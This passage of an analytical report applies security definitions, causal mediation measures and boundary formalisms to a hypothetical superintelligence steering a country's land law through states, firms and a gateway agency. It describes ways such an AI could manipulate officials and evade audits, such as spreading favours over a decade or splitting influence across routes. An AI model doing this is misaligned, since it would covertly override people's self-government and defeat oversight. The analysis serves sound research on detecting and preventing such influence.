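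TO-security is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly tell for every finite machine whether it is TO-secure. The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle in which the solver gets two numbered lists of words and has to find a series of numbers that spells out the same text from either list. No algorithm can tell in general whether such a puzzle has a solution. Eggert and colleagues turned each puzzle into a machine with four parties that violates TO-security exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could check TO-security could also tell whether the puzzle has a solution. The policy is the same for every puzzle and has only four arrows.

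This is awkward because TO-security comes closest to the rule that a gateway should have seen what it passes on. An engineer can still settle many cases, because a machine that fails the TA test also fails TO-security, and one that passes the purge test satisfies it. If a machine passes the TA test but fails the purge test, somebody has to find a proof for that particular design.

Even the polynomial-time results would be of little use for a whole society, because the time is polynomial in the number of *states*, and each additional yes-or-no fact doubles that number. If K's government consisted only of 300 officials, each for or against the land law, it would have 2^300 states, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

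Engineers avoid searching every possible history by controlling access, so that nobody has permission to write where a forbidden reader can look. Van der Meyden (2015) showed that a machine is TA-secure if and only if Rushby's step-by-step conditions can be used to prove it. He also showed that any system of read and write permissions compatible with the policy is TA-secure. Chong and van der Meyden extended this to policies that also limit what a trusted component may release. For these policies, engineers check the permissions for the whole system and then verify only the trusted components.

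H could partly copy this approach. It could keep a register of who may meet whom, who may hold contracts with S and which offices may accept S's documents, and focus its scrutiny on G. The register would be much leakier than a computer's file permissions, because people talk. H would also depend on what G does with the material it receives.

### What a gateway should let through

A policy graph doesn't specify whether the intermediary, G, forwards everything it receives, summarises it or discards most of it. In *What is intransitive noninterference?*, Roscoe and Goldsmith (1999) criticised Haigh and Young's definition for letting a single action by G release everything the source, S, did beforehand, including things G never chose to pass on. If S has sent G a hundred reports and G releases one, the definition allows H's view to depend on all hundred.

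Roscoe and Goldsmith derived a stricter definition from the idea that a secure system should look deterministic to the receiver. Their objection is separate from van der Meyden's, and TA- and TO-security do not resolve it. TA-security allows each of G's actions to carry everything G could know, and TO-security allows each to carry everything G has seen.

Chong and van der Meyden deal with the problem by attaching a *filter function* to an arrow. Each time G acts, the function uses the history so far and G's action to determine what may pass to H. Nothing else may pass, and the function can return nothing. The system usually cannot enforce a filter from outside, so the designers have to trust the component to apply it.

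One example is an electronic election. Voters can send anything to the election authority, but a filter called *results* restricts what comes back. The filter's output must stay the same if voters swap votes among themselves, so it can include vote totals but not ballots with names on them. From this rule about one component, Chong and van der Meyden prove a property of the whole system: if Alice thinks it possible that Bob voted for Obama and Charlie for Romney, she must also think it possible that they voted the other way round.

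Another example is a government agency that publishes some of its files but must never reveal anything about its covert employees. The filter releases only what the downgrader would have known if the covert employees had been cut off from everyone else, so the public learns nothing that depends on what those employees did.

G could use filters of both kinds. A weekly digest in alphabetical order would be the same whichever report came first, so S could no longer signal by sending a report at nine rather than eleven o'clock. A filter for reports on crop diseases might let through the name of the disease, the affected districts and field trial results, and drop S's opinions about land ownership.

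Chong and van der Meyden require a filter to depend only on information that the component is allowed to have. If two histories would leave G with the same information, the filter must treat them alike. A rule such as "release only the reports that S wrote without hoping to influence the land vote" therefore cannot be a filter for G, because it depends on S's motives, and an honest report and a manipulative one may contain the same words.

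### Who chooses what gets through

A filter limits what each release may contain, but G's officials still choose when to release something and which report to take up. If S can influence those choices, it can steer H with material that passes every filter. Programmers face a similar problem whenever a program has to release part of a secret. To address it, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, label all data by how secret it is and how far it can be trusted. A program *declassifies* data when it marks the data as less secret, and *endorses* data when it treats the data as more trustworthy than whatever influenced it.

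S's reports go only to G, and G declassifies a report by releasing it. G also endorses whatever it publishes, because Parliament takes a paper more seriously if it comes from G than if it comes straight from S.

*Robust declassification* requires that an attacker cannot influence what a program releases, either by changing the data or by affecting the decision to release it. The test compares four runs, combining two possible secrets with two possible attacks. If the public cannot tell the secrets apart under one attack, it must not be able to tell them apart under the other. For G, the secrets could be that a crop disease is spreading and that it is not. The attacks could be S sending the officials a plain report and S sending them the same report after months of lobbying. If the officials would keep the finding to themselves after the plain report, they must also do so after the lobbying.

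Cecchetti and colleagues exclude attacks that reveal less only because the attacker was inept, since such attacks don't show how secure the program is. The same exception makes sense for G. If S sends a report too garbled to use, the officials will release less than they would have from a clear one, but this doesn't show that S is steering them.

Their example of a sealed-bid auction shows why endorsement needs its own rule. Alice sends her bid to the auctioneer, who broadcasts it in a form that nobody can read yet. Bob then submits a bid defined as Alice's bid plus one, so he always wins without learning her number. The auctioneer wrongly accepts this bid as Bob's own, even though it contains information that Bob could not read. *Transparent endorsement* prevents this by allowing a program to endorse data only if the party that supplied it could have read it.

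A gateway could make the auctioneer's mistake with second opinions. Suppose S sends G a confidential report on the land law, and G asks K for an independent view. K replies that it supports whatever S has recommended. K has not read the report, so its reply adds nothing to S's recommendation. If the officials treat it as a second opinion, they count S twice. Under transparent endorsement, they would ignore any support from people who could not have read what they were supporting.

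Another of their examples, from earlier work by Wittbold and Johnson, involves a program that reveals a secret through the step meant to protect it. The program draws a random bit, x, and shows it to a user who has access to secrets. The user sends back a bit, y, and the program publishes the two combined, as 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who doesn't know x learns nothing about y from the result. But the user knows x, and can reveal a secret bit z by sending z combined with x in the same way. When the program combines that bit with x again, the x cancels out and the program publishes z. An official who follows a fixed procedure for making S's data safe could unknowingly pass on S's influence in a similar way if S knows the procedure in advance.

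Robust declassification and transparent endorsement together make up *nonmalleable information flow*. Cecchetti and colleagues built a small programming language that guarantees it. *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference* (Ren, Acay and Myers, 2025) describes a simple rule that is sufficient for it and that a compiler can check. Under this rule, anything a program declassifies or endorses must be at least as trusted as it is secret. G would follow something like this rule if it repeated S's field trials with its own staff and published its own results. It would then release much less, but it would also lose most of the benefit of having a superintelligence to ask.

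### A gateway that S has won over

Suppose S has worked with G's officials for ten years, has usually been right, and has convinced them that the land law is a good idea. They read and understand everything S sends them, and they release the reports that help the case for the law, without anyone lying or breaking a rule.

This arrangement passes Haigh and Young's test. S's ten years of persuasion came before G's latest action, so ipurge deletes none of it. TA-security holds because the policy lets the officials know everything S told them, and TO-security holds because they have read it. The arrangement would fail the original purge test, but so does every system with a working gateway. A filter would not help much either, because each report the officials select may pass it.

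Robust declassification does detect the problem, because it compares runs in which S treats the officials differently but the findings are the same. Without the ten years of persuasion, the officials would have released different reports. This is hard to establish in practice. Two runs can expose a violation of ordinary noninterference, but Cecchetti and colleagues show that nonmalleable information flow needs four. H has a record of only one run, what actually happened, and even a complete copy of G's files would not show what the officials would have done if S had treated them differently.

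H could approximate the other runs by experiment. It could divide G's staff into panels that do not confer, give some of them S's report as written and others a neutral summary of the same findings, and compare what they decide to release. A second pair of documents with the findings reversed would complete the set of four. If the panels that read S's own wording released the favourable findings and held back the unfavourable ones, and the others did not, S's presentation would be influencing the gateway's decisions. The experiment would detect persuasion by the report itself but not the effect of the previous ten years, since every panel has been through them.

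Dependence is harder to detect than persuasion. G might be quite sceptical of S and still use S's software to check S's figures, because nothing else is good enough. In the terms Ren and colleagues use, G has delegated its integrity to S, which means it accepts whatever S accepts. Formally, any attacker who controls S also controls G, and G's endorsement adds no assurance beyond S's own.

Delegation also makes a system easier to certify. Ren and colleagues prove that each added assumption of trust leaves fewer attackers to consider, so at least as many programs count as secure as before. If H's analysts assume in their model that G trusts S, they exclude the case of a hostile S facing an independent G, which is the case H set up the gateway to handle. They would have to ask separately whether the assumption was wise.

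H could keep part of G's staff from any contact with S, much as the agency's filter is based on what the downgrader would have known without the covert employees. These officials would use their own tools and see S's reports only when they had to judge them. They would be slower and make more mistakes than colleagues who used S's software, so G's managers would be under constant pressure to close the unit. If they closed it, H would have no officials left whose decisions could show what G would do without S.

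## Measuring influence that arrives through someone else

The definitions from computer security give a yes-or-no answer to whether H would see a difference without S's actions. Because K relies on S's advice, the answer will almost always be yes, whether S changed the wording of a customs form or decided who may own land in H. H's parliament would want to know how large the influence was and which route it took. Researchers who study cause and effect have measures for both.

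### Splitting an effect by route

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) starts from the *total effect*, which a controlled experiment measures by setting the cause to one value, then to another, and comparing the outcomes. The *direct effect* is the part that doesn't pass through any intermediate variable. Pearl's example is a lawsuit over discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect which qualifications she acquires, and her qualifications affect whether she gets the job, but the employer is responsible only for the direct effect of her sex on the decision. Under a direct-only commitment, S is likewise responsible only for its direct effect on H.

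Suppose we can put numbers on S's effort to promote the land law, K's pressure on H, and support for the law in H's parliament, and that each responds in proportion to the one before:

K = 0.8 × S + other influences on K

H = 0.5 × K + other influences on H

If S increases its effort by one unit, K presses 0.8 units harder and support in H rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. S does not appear in the second equation, so its direct effect is 0 and its relayed effect is 0.4, which means S has kept a commitment to avoid only direct influence.

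In a linear model like this one, effects multiply along a route and add up across routes. If S also moves F by 0.6, and F moves H by 0.5, the second route adds 0.3 and the total is 0.7. Routes can also cancel. If the route through F were −0.4, because S's services led the firm to lobby against the law, the total effect would be zero even though both K and F relayed S's influence. An analyst who compared only the level of support with and without S would find no effect.

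Politics is rarely linear, and Pearl's main contribution is a pair of definitions that don't need it to be:

- The *natural direct effect* is the change in H if S acts but the intermediaries behave as they would have done if S had kept quiet.
- The *natural indirect effect* is the change in H if S keeps quiet but the intermediaries behave as they would have done if S had acted.

An analyst can also measure a *controlled* direct effect by fixing the intermediaries' behaviour at a chosen level. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when she is on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on her, because that effect is calculated with the amount of aspirin she would take without the drug, which is none. It does have a controlled direct effect when the analyst fixes her aspirin at a normal dose.

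S could exploit the difference between the natural and controlled direct effects. Suppose it writes to every member of H's parliament, and the letters persuade them only because S also got K's ambassador to vouch for it. The natural direct effect of the letters is zero, because without S the ambassador would have vouched for nobody, and without his support the letters would have persuaded nobody. A direct-only commitment that used this measure would let S write to parliament, so it should use the controlled direct effect instead.

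The same example shows why the natural direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Neither the letters nor the ambassador is enough to pass the law alone, but together they are. Pearl proved that the total effect of starting to act equals the indirect effect of starting minus the direct effect of *stopping*. Here the indirect effect of starting is 0 and the direct effect of stopping is −1, because the law fails if S withdraws its letters while the ambassador still vouches for it. The total is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear model, the direct effect of stopping is the negative of the direct effect of starting, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects of starting.

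A *path-specific effect* applies the same idea to any set of routes. The analyst lets S's action flow along the chosen arrows and gives every other arrow the value it would have carried if S had kept quiet. To check a named-channel commitment, the analyst would test whether the effect along all routes that avoid the gateway G is zero.

The analyst has to test those routes together. Suppose the law passes only if K and F both press for it, and each does so only at S's request. Either route alone has zero effect, because whoever is on the other route stays silent, but the two together get the law passed. S could therefore pass an audit that tests routes one at a time by making sure that no single route is ever enough.

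All of these measures also depend on a baseline. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper on the information theory of such effects, notes that Pearl defines the size of an effect for one value of the cause compared with a reference value. Silence is the obvious reference for S. But if K's government has consulted S every day for ten years, S could argue that its usual advice is the proper baseline, which would put its measured influence close to zero.

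### What experiments cannot separate

Suppose K both submits written evidence to G and sends its ambassador to lobby parliament. A named-channel commitment allows S's influence to arrive through the evidence but not through the ambassador, so H wants to measure the ambassador's route alone. To do that, H must imagine a case in which the ambassador lobbies as though S had advised K but the evidence reads as though S had not, which would require K to be both advised and unadvised.

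Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved that no set of experiments can determine an effect like this. The problem is that the chosen routes lead to a party, K, from which one chosen route and one excluded route both continue to the outcome. Statisticians call such a party a *recanting witness*. If the model has no hidden common causes, only a recanting witness can prevent experiments from determining the size of a path-specific effect.

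Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Experiments can determine how AZT would affect survival if patients took only as many painkillers as they would have taken without AZT. Experiments cannot answer the same question for antibiotics, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, and the analyst wants to remove only the effect through the antibiotics.

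The experiments cannot always detect influence. Suppose one of K's ministers, picked at random, decides K's position on the land law. S briefs a random half of the ministers. Half of the briefed ministers support the law, and so do half of the others. The briefing may have changed nobody's mind, or it may have changed everybody's, turning every supporter into an opponent and every opponent into a supporter. No experiment can distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same minister both briefed and unbriefed.

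Suppose that parliament will reject the law if K's ambassador contradicts K's written evidence, and will otherwise pass it. If the briefing changes nobody's mind, S's influence through the ambassador has no effect. If it changes everybody's mind, the imagined ambassador always contradicts the imagined evidence and the law always fails. Every experiment gives the same results in both cases, but the path-specific effect is zero in the first and as large as possible in the second.

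Avin and colleagues also found that if experiments *can* determine a path-specific effect, it is equivalent to one in which all the excluded routes separate from the chosen ones at the source. H could use this result by asking K either to lobby or to submit evidence to G, but not both. The permitted and forbidden routes would then separate at S instead of inside K's government.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) restates questions about routes of influence so that a future randomised trial could answer them, without imagining one party in two conditions at once. It proves that this approach stays closely tied to Pearl's except where there is a recanting witness. But H has only one neighbour like K, and nobody is going to assign S's advice to K at random, so H could at best simulate K's government and trust the simulation's assumptions.

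### Chains of causes that come to nothing

Even if S influenced K and K influenced H, S may not have influenced H, so tracing the chain may not be a substitute for measurement. Philosophers call a relation *transitive* if, whenever it holds from S to K and from K to H, it also holds from S to H. David Lewis, who gave the best-known account of causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, held that causation is transitive. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, argues that it isn't.

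One of Hitchcock's examples comes from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A right-handed terrorist is about to set off a bomb when a dog bites his right hand, so he pushes the button with his left hand instead and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to push with his left hand, and pushing with his left hand caused the explosion, but hardly anyone would say that the bite caused the explosion. Hitchcock writes this as two equations. D is 1 if the dog bites and 0 if not. P is 0 if the man doesn't push, 1 if he pushes with his right hand and 2 if he uses his left. Then P = 1 + D, and the bomb explodes if P is 1 or 2. D affects P, and P affects whether the bomb explodes, but D doesn't affect whether the bomb explodes because P is never 0, whatever the dog does.

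Suppose K has already decided to demand the land law, and S persuades K's ministers to make the demand in an open letter instead of at a private dinner. H's parliament passes the law, as it would have after the dinner. Influence travelled along the arrows from S to K and from K to H, but S did not affect whether the law passed. S would still fail a noninterference test, because H saw a letter instead of a dinner invitation. A commitment therefore has to specify whether it protects everything H observes or only what H decides.

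The answer also depends on which alternatives we take seriously. Hitchcock points out that if the dog might have mauled the terrorist too badly for him to push the button, we might well count the mere bite as a cause of the explosion. Similarly, S could perhaps have talked K's ministers out of their demand. If H takes that possibility seriously, it can reasonably complain that the law passed because S only edited the letter.

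The second example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, involves two routes that cancel. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder did not save his life. In H, S might urge K to press for the law, and K's pressure might annoy the parties in parliament so much that they unite to defeat a bill that would have failed anyway. S's urging led to their unity, and their unity defeated the bill, but S didn't defeat it.

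Hitchcock argues that a cause needs an *active route* to its effect. To test a route, the analyst holds everything on the other routes at its actual value, changes the cause, and checks whether the outcome changes. The test works less cleanly for the boulder. Adding a variable for the boulder's presence a metre from the hiker's head, and holding it fixed, makes the route through ducking active, because without the fall a boulder would still somehow be there and the hiker would not have ducked. Hitchcock dismisses this model as too far-fetched, but S's lawyers and H's lawyers would probably disagree about which variables were far-fetched. Gallow's *How to Trace a Causal Process* has since proposed a theory in which adding variables never overturns a positive verdict.

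The active-route test also catches influence that a simple comparison of what happens with and without an act would miss. In another of Hitchcock's cases, a trainee assassin shoots his victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if he loses his nerve. The victim would have died anyway, but the trainee's shot killed him. Suppose S persuades K to demand the law, and a second superintelligence, T, would have done so if S hadn't. Deleting S's persuasion changes nothing in H, because T steps in. But if T's silence is held fixed, what happens in H depends on S's persuasion. The formal noninterference test would also catch S, because it covers sequences in which T never acts. An investigator who considered only what would have happened in this particular case without the persuasion would clear S, and would clear T if their roles were reversed.

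In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl also conclude that causation isn't transitive. They discuss Hall's distinction between an event *producing* an outcome, which he thinks is transitive, and the outcome merely *depending* on the event, which isn't. The debate isn't over, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) reports that forty years of discussion have cast doubt on every simple counterfactual analysis. H could still use a register of S's contacts with K and K's contacts with H to see where to look for influence, but would then have to work out whether the outcome depended on it.

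### How much noise protects H

Messages get garbled as they pass from one party to another, and one might hope that by the time S's wishes had gone through K's ministries and K's embassy, little of them would be left. Information theory has an exact version of this hope, the *data-processing inequality*. If everything H learns about S comes through K, then

I(S; H) ≤ I(S; K) and I(S; H) ≤ I(K; H),

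where I is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. K can lose information about S's message but cannot add any.

Suppose S wants to send "yes" or "no", each equally likely, and K gets it wrong 10% of the time. The link from S to K then carries 0.53 bits. If H also misunderstands K 10% of the time, the message arrives wrong when exactly one of the two links fails, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, and the whole chain carries 0.32 bits. With five such links, the error rate would be 34% and only 0.08 bits would get through, so a long chain protects H.

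But S can use several chains at once. If it sends the same message through five neighbours, each with an 18% chance of error, and H believes the majority, H gets the wrong message only 4.4% of the time. Together the five chains carry 0.74 bits, more than a single noisy link could carry on its own. With eleven neighbours the error falls to 0.7%. These figures assume that the neighbours' errors are independent. Five governments that all relied on the same newspaper would reduce the error less. S could get much the same benefit from a single neighbour by repeating the message, as long as the errors in each attempt were independent.

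Limiting the number of bits would not limit the consequences either. The vote on the land law is yes or no, so if parliament is evenly divided, a single bit that reaches the one undecided member can decide whether the law passes.

Mutual information can be zero even when influence is complete. If S recommended the land law to K every day without fail, the recommendation would be fully predictable and so carry no information, but the law might still pass only because S recommended it. Mutual information measures how well someone could infer what S did by watching H, whereas influence is about how H would have behaved if S had done something else.

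### A boundary with a way in

*«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an AI safety proposal by the researcher Andrew Critch, defines the edge of a domain using mutual information. It divides the world into four parts. A living system has an inside, called its viscera, a *passive boundary* that takes in influence from outside, as the senses do, and an *active boundary* that sends influence out, as actions do. Everything else is the environment. Critch means this to cover cells, people and nations, so it could cover H. The inside would be parliament's deliberations, the active boundary would be H's laws and treaties, and the passive boundary would include its embassies, newspapers and post rooms.

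*Infiltration* is influence that gets inside without going through the passive boundary. In words instead of Critch's letters, its size at time t is

I(inside and active boundary at t+1; environment at t | inside, active and passive boundary at t).

The bar means "given". The formula measures how much knowing about the outside world would improve a prediction of what H will think and do next, if the predictor already knew everything about H's current inside and boundary. If this amount is zero at every step, nothing gets in except through the passive boundary. A mirror-image formula for *exfiltration* measures what leaks out of H other than through its actions.

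Critch then combines the values for all the time steps, but leaves open whether to average them or take the largest. The choice matters for a parliament. If one bit leaked in on the day of the vote and none on the other 364 days of the year, the average would be less than 0.003 bits a day, while the maximum would be one bit.

Suppose K's ambassador delivers the demand that S talked K into. The demand enters H's passive boundary when the embassy's note reaches the post room. Once we know what the note contains, knowing that S was behind it doesn't help us predict what parliament will do, so infiltration is zero. The same is true if S writes to parliament directly. Critch's measure would therefore permit even the letters that a direct-only commitment forbids. It would, however, detect S altering the files on parliament's servers through a route that H had never treated as an input.

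*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a simplified account of Critch's post, defends this as what people want. They want to take in information and then decide what to do about it, rather than have their surroundings control them directly, much as a bacterium lets molecules in through its channels but not through a hole in its membrane. A commenter objected that knowing an attacker can get in only by the front door isn't much comfort. The commenter added that someone surrounded by a superintelligent environment that doesn't filter its output for their safety might have to shut out all input for a very long time.

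Critch offers a partial answer. Crossing a boundary isn't always a violation, since two single-celled organisms can open up to exchange DNA while each follows its own way of making decisions. His definition also requires a living system to keep making decisions that preserve it as a decision-maker. If S's letters persuaded parliament to hand over all its powers, H would stop being a living system in this sense, even though infiltration had been zero throughout. But the land law would leave parliament sitting and voting as before, so this requirement would not rule it out.

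It may also be unclear where the boundary runs. Scott Garrabrant, another AI researcher, doubted that every part of a boundary belongs clearly to one side, since both sides or neither may control some parts. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to decide which side controls each part more. G would be a hard case because H employs its officials but S writes most of what they read.

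Abram Demski's post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* raises a more basic objection, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, make what is inside the blanket statistically independent of what is outside. Demski considers a model made of points in space and time. If a grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it sees, no fixed set of points will always contain the whole grasshopper and nothing else. One could build a model that treats the grasshopper as a single object, but that requires finding its boundary first, without using the blanket.

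John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any quantity that gives the required independence, not only a fixed set of points. One example is the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski then added a note that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must fit into a causal model. He still thought that dropping this requirement had a drawback, because Critch wanted to distinguish inputs from outputs, and that distinction is causal. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* mentions three other researchers who disagreed with the original argument. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* makes a related complaint about work in neuroscience and biology, that writers confuse a tool for statistical inference with a physical boundary in the world.

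Human domains also aren't confined to one place. H's government may store its records on servers in K, and its ministers may do much of their thinking in conversations with the AI system A. A boundary around the parliament building would leave out much of how H makes decisions, but if the boundary included everything that contributes to those decisions, it might include A, and A's influence on the ministers would then count as internal.

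### Having influence and aiming at it

These measures all assess what S's actions did to H. A designer could instead make sure that S has nothing to gain from changing H. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to train an AI system with this property. The paper calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Its example is a person's political beliefs, and H's laws would be another.

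Ordinary training rewards a system for results however it gets them. If changing someone's beliefs leads to a higher reward, the system has an incentive to change them. In the causal diagrams that Farquhar and colleagues use, such an incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the system's action to something delicate, such as a person's beliefs, and from there to the reward. A *path-specific objective* breaks the chain by scoring each action as though the delicate thing had developed as it would have under some default behaviour, so the system gains nothing by changing it.

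They illustrate this with a robot that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the designers score every plan as though the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way. It won't move the person to reach its goal, but it will take advantage of a change that has already happened.

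The second test simulated a service that recommends articles. Users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them, so the service can get more clicks by making their tastes narrower and more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated those tastes as delicate. With the path-specific objective, users' tastes drifted more slowly, and the recommendations remained about as accurate. Tastes still drifted, though, and did so somewhat even when the service chose articles at random, because in this simulation showing users anything changes what they like.

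So the method protects H only if H's politics can withstand influence that nobody intended, a property Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove. People have had little experience of withstanding influence from a superintelligence that advises all their neighbours.

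Applied to S, the objective would score its advice to K as though H's laws had developed without S's influence. The paper's diagram cuts the arrows into the delicate state from the rest of the world as well as from the system's own actions, so S would have no reason to influence H's laws through K, F or A either. If only the direct arrow were cut, S could still gain from influence relayed through any of them. The objective restricts what S may aim at more than a direct-only commitment would, but it doesn't limit what S may cause. S might recommend cheaper food imports to K purely for the good of K's economy, and K might then press H to open its land to K's farming companies, in which case H would get the same law as if S had planned it.

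Measuring how much S has influenced H requires an accurate estimate of how H's laws would have developed without S, which experiments generally can't provide over several time steps. The method avoids this problem because the designers can remove the incentive with any estimate that S's actions cannot change. Even a poor estimate will do, such as assuming that H's laws stay exactly as they are, although it may lead S to plan badly.

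It has to happen in training, though, so S's developers would have to do it, and H would need a way to check that they had. The developers would also have to decide what to do about the route through G. If they left it intact, so that S could gain from H acting on its reports, S would again have a reason to spend ten years winning over G's officials. If they cut it, S would lose that reason to send G anything useful, and H would have to hope that S was rewarded for its reports in some other way.

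## How influence travels through states, firms and other AI systems

So far, this report has treated K, F and A abstractly. Real third parties carry influence for different reasons. A government may want something from S or fear losing it, a firm may like S's prices, and an AI system may resemble S because somebody trained it on S's output. All of this happens today with governments and ordinary AI models in S's place, though researchers have measured some of these routes of influence far better than others.

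### States: payment, pressure and dependence

Pressing H for the land law would cost K something, if only goodwill. S can overcome K's reluctance by paying it, by threatening it, or by becoming so useful that K's ministers worry about losing S without hearing any threat. One inequality covers all three. K presses for the law if

r + p × d > c,

where r is the reward, c is what pressing would cost K, d is the damage to K if S withdrew its services, and p is how much likelier K's ministers think a withdrawal becomes if they refuse. Payment raises r, pressure raises p and dependence raises d. If c is 10 and d is 1,000, any p above 1% is enough with no reward at all, and a nervous minister could arrive at 1% before S had said a word.

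Payment is the easiest to measure. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, looked for it in American aid to members of the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise military action. Five permanent members hold vetoes, and ten other countries serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately. A resolution needs nine votes, so even when all five permanent members agree, they need at least four more. If the United States wants the Council to act against a country, it has a reason to reward temporary members for their votes. The United States is then in S's position, a temporary member in K's, and the country facing the resolution in H's.

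Kuziemko and Werker compared the aid each developing country received on and off the Council between 1946 and 2001, allowing for worldwide and regional trends in aid. American aid was 59% higher on average while a country held a seat, though that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Differences between years are better evidence. The economists sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. A seat brought essentially no extra American aid in the years with the fewest articles, and nearly 170% more in the years with the most. Countries campaign for their seats years ahead, so they can hardly time their terms to coincide with a crisis.

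The extra aid began in the year a country won its seat and had mostly ended within two years of the country leaving. This counts against two innocent explanations. If the seat had only drawn attention to a poor country's needs, the aid should have outlasted the seat, and if rising countries tended to win both seats and aid, the aid shouldn't have followed the news.

Aid from UN agencies also rose, by 53% in the busiest years. UNICEF, the children's fund, seems to account for much of this increase, and every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. Aid from agencies over which the United States had less control showed a weaker pattern or none. The United States therefore apparently used UNICEF as a further intermediary to reach some Council members. A later working paper, *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, uses voting records from 1960 to 2015 to argue that major powers give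 favours through such organizations when their own voters would dislike seeing them.

A typical temporary member received about $16 million a year in extra American aid, and $45 million in a busy year, which is little money for a say in war and peace. Temporary members received this aid even though a standard index of voting power gives each of them less than 0.2% of the Council's power, against 19.6% for each permanent member.

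The study could not establish whether the money changed any votes. Nobody can observe how a member would have voted without it, and governments rarely call a vote they expect to lose. The 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq, for example, never came to a vote. Kuziemko and Werker therefore measured the arrow from S to K rather well but did not measure the one from K to H.

Pressure is harder to find in the figures. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq in 1991. The cut is on record because the threat, if there was one, failed. If Yemen had voted yes, its aid would have continued and the data would show nothing unusual. An auditor who tracks benefits from S to K will therefore see the payments and the failed threats, but not the threats that worked.

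Dependence needn't involve any act by the stronger party. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives two examples among governments. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest AI model when it came out in March 2026, received money from the government's national AI programme. But its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Singapore's flagship model builds on Qwen, from China's Alibaba. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that such dependence gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". In the inequality, that leverage is d. A press report that Beijing might restrict foreign access to its best models would raise p, whether or not Beijing meant it as a threat.

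The leverage is limited because a government that has already downloaded a model can keep using it. Japan and Singapore would lose only future versions. K would lose much more if S stopped answering, because S reworks the national budget every week and K would have nothing comparable to keep using. If several superintelligences offered K similar advice, d would shrink again, because K could switch.

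S could also reward K in ways that the United States couldn't. It might give K a vaccine design or a better harvest forecast, which would take S almost no effort and be worth billions to K. The American payments were detectable because they rose and fell with the Council's business. If S foresaw the land vote ten years ahead, it could spread its favours evenly over the decade, and a study designed like Kuziemko and Werker's would find no pattern.

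### Firms: products that people choose

F can influence H without going through a reluctant government, because people in H buy what F sells and are usually glad to. Suppose F is a bank that uses S's software to decide how much to lend against farmland. The software sets lower limits for land that outsiders may not buy, because the bank would struggle to resell it. Farmers learn that they could borrow twice as much against their fields if the law let outsiders buy them, so they ask parliament to change it. Neither the bank nor S has lobbied anyone, and the software's valuation may be accurate.

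American companies have recently gone through the first steps of such a process. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why those companies build on Chinese *open-weight models*, which anyone can download, run and modify because their developers publish the numbers learned in training. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

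American companies had ordinary commercial reasons to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text, and that Airbnb valued the freedom to modify open models. In August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share across all American use could be lower, because OpenRouter's customers shop around and may favour cheap models more than most, or higher, because OpenRouter's records omit companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

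Those private copies matter for relayed influence. The House committees point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that keep the original's training without disclosing where it came from. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. F could easily be using a descendant of S's work without knowing it, and F's customers in H would be one step further from its source.

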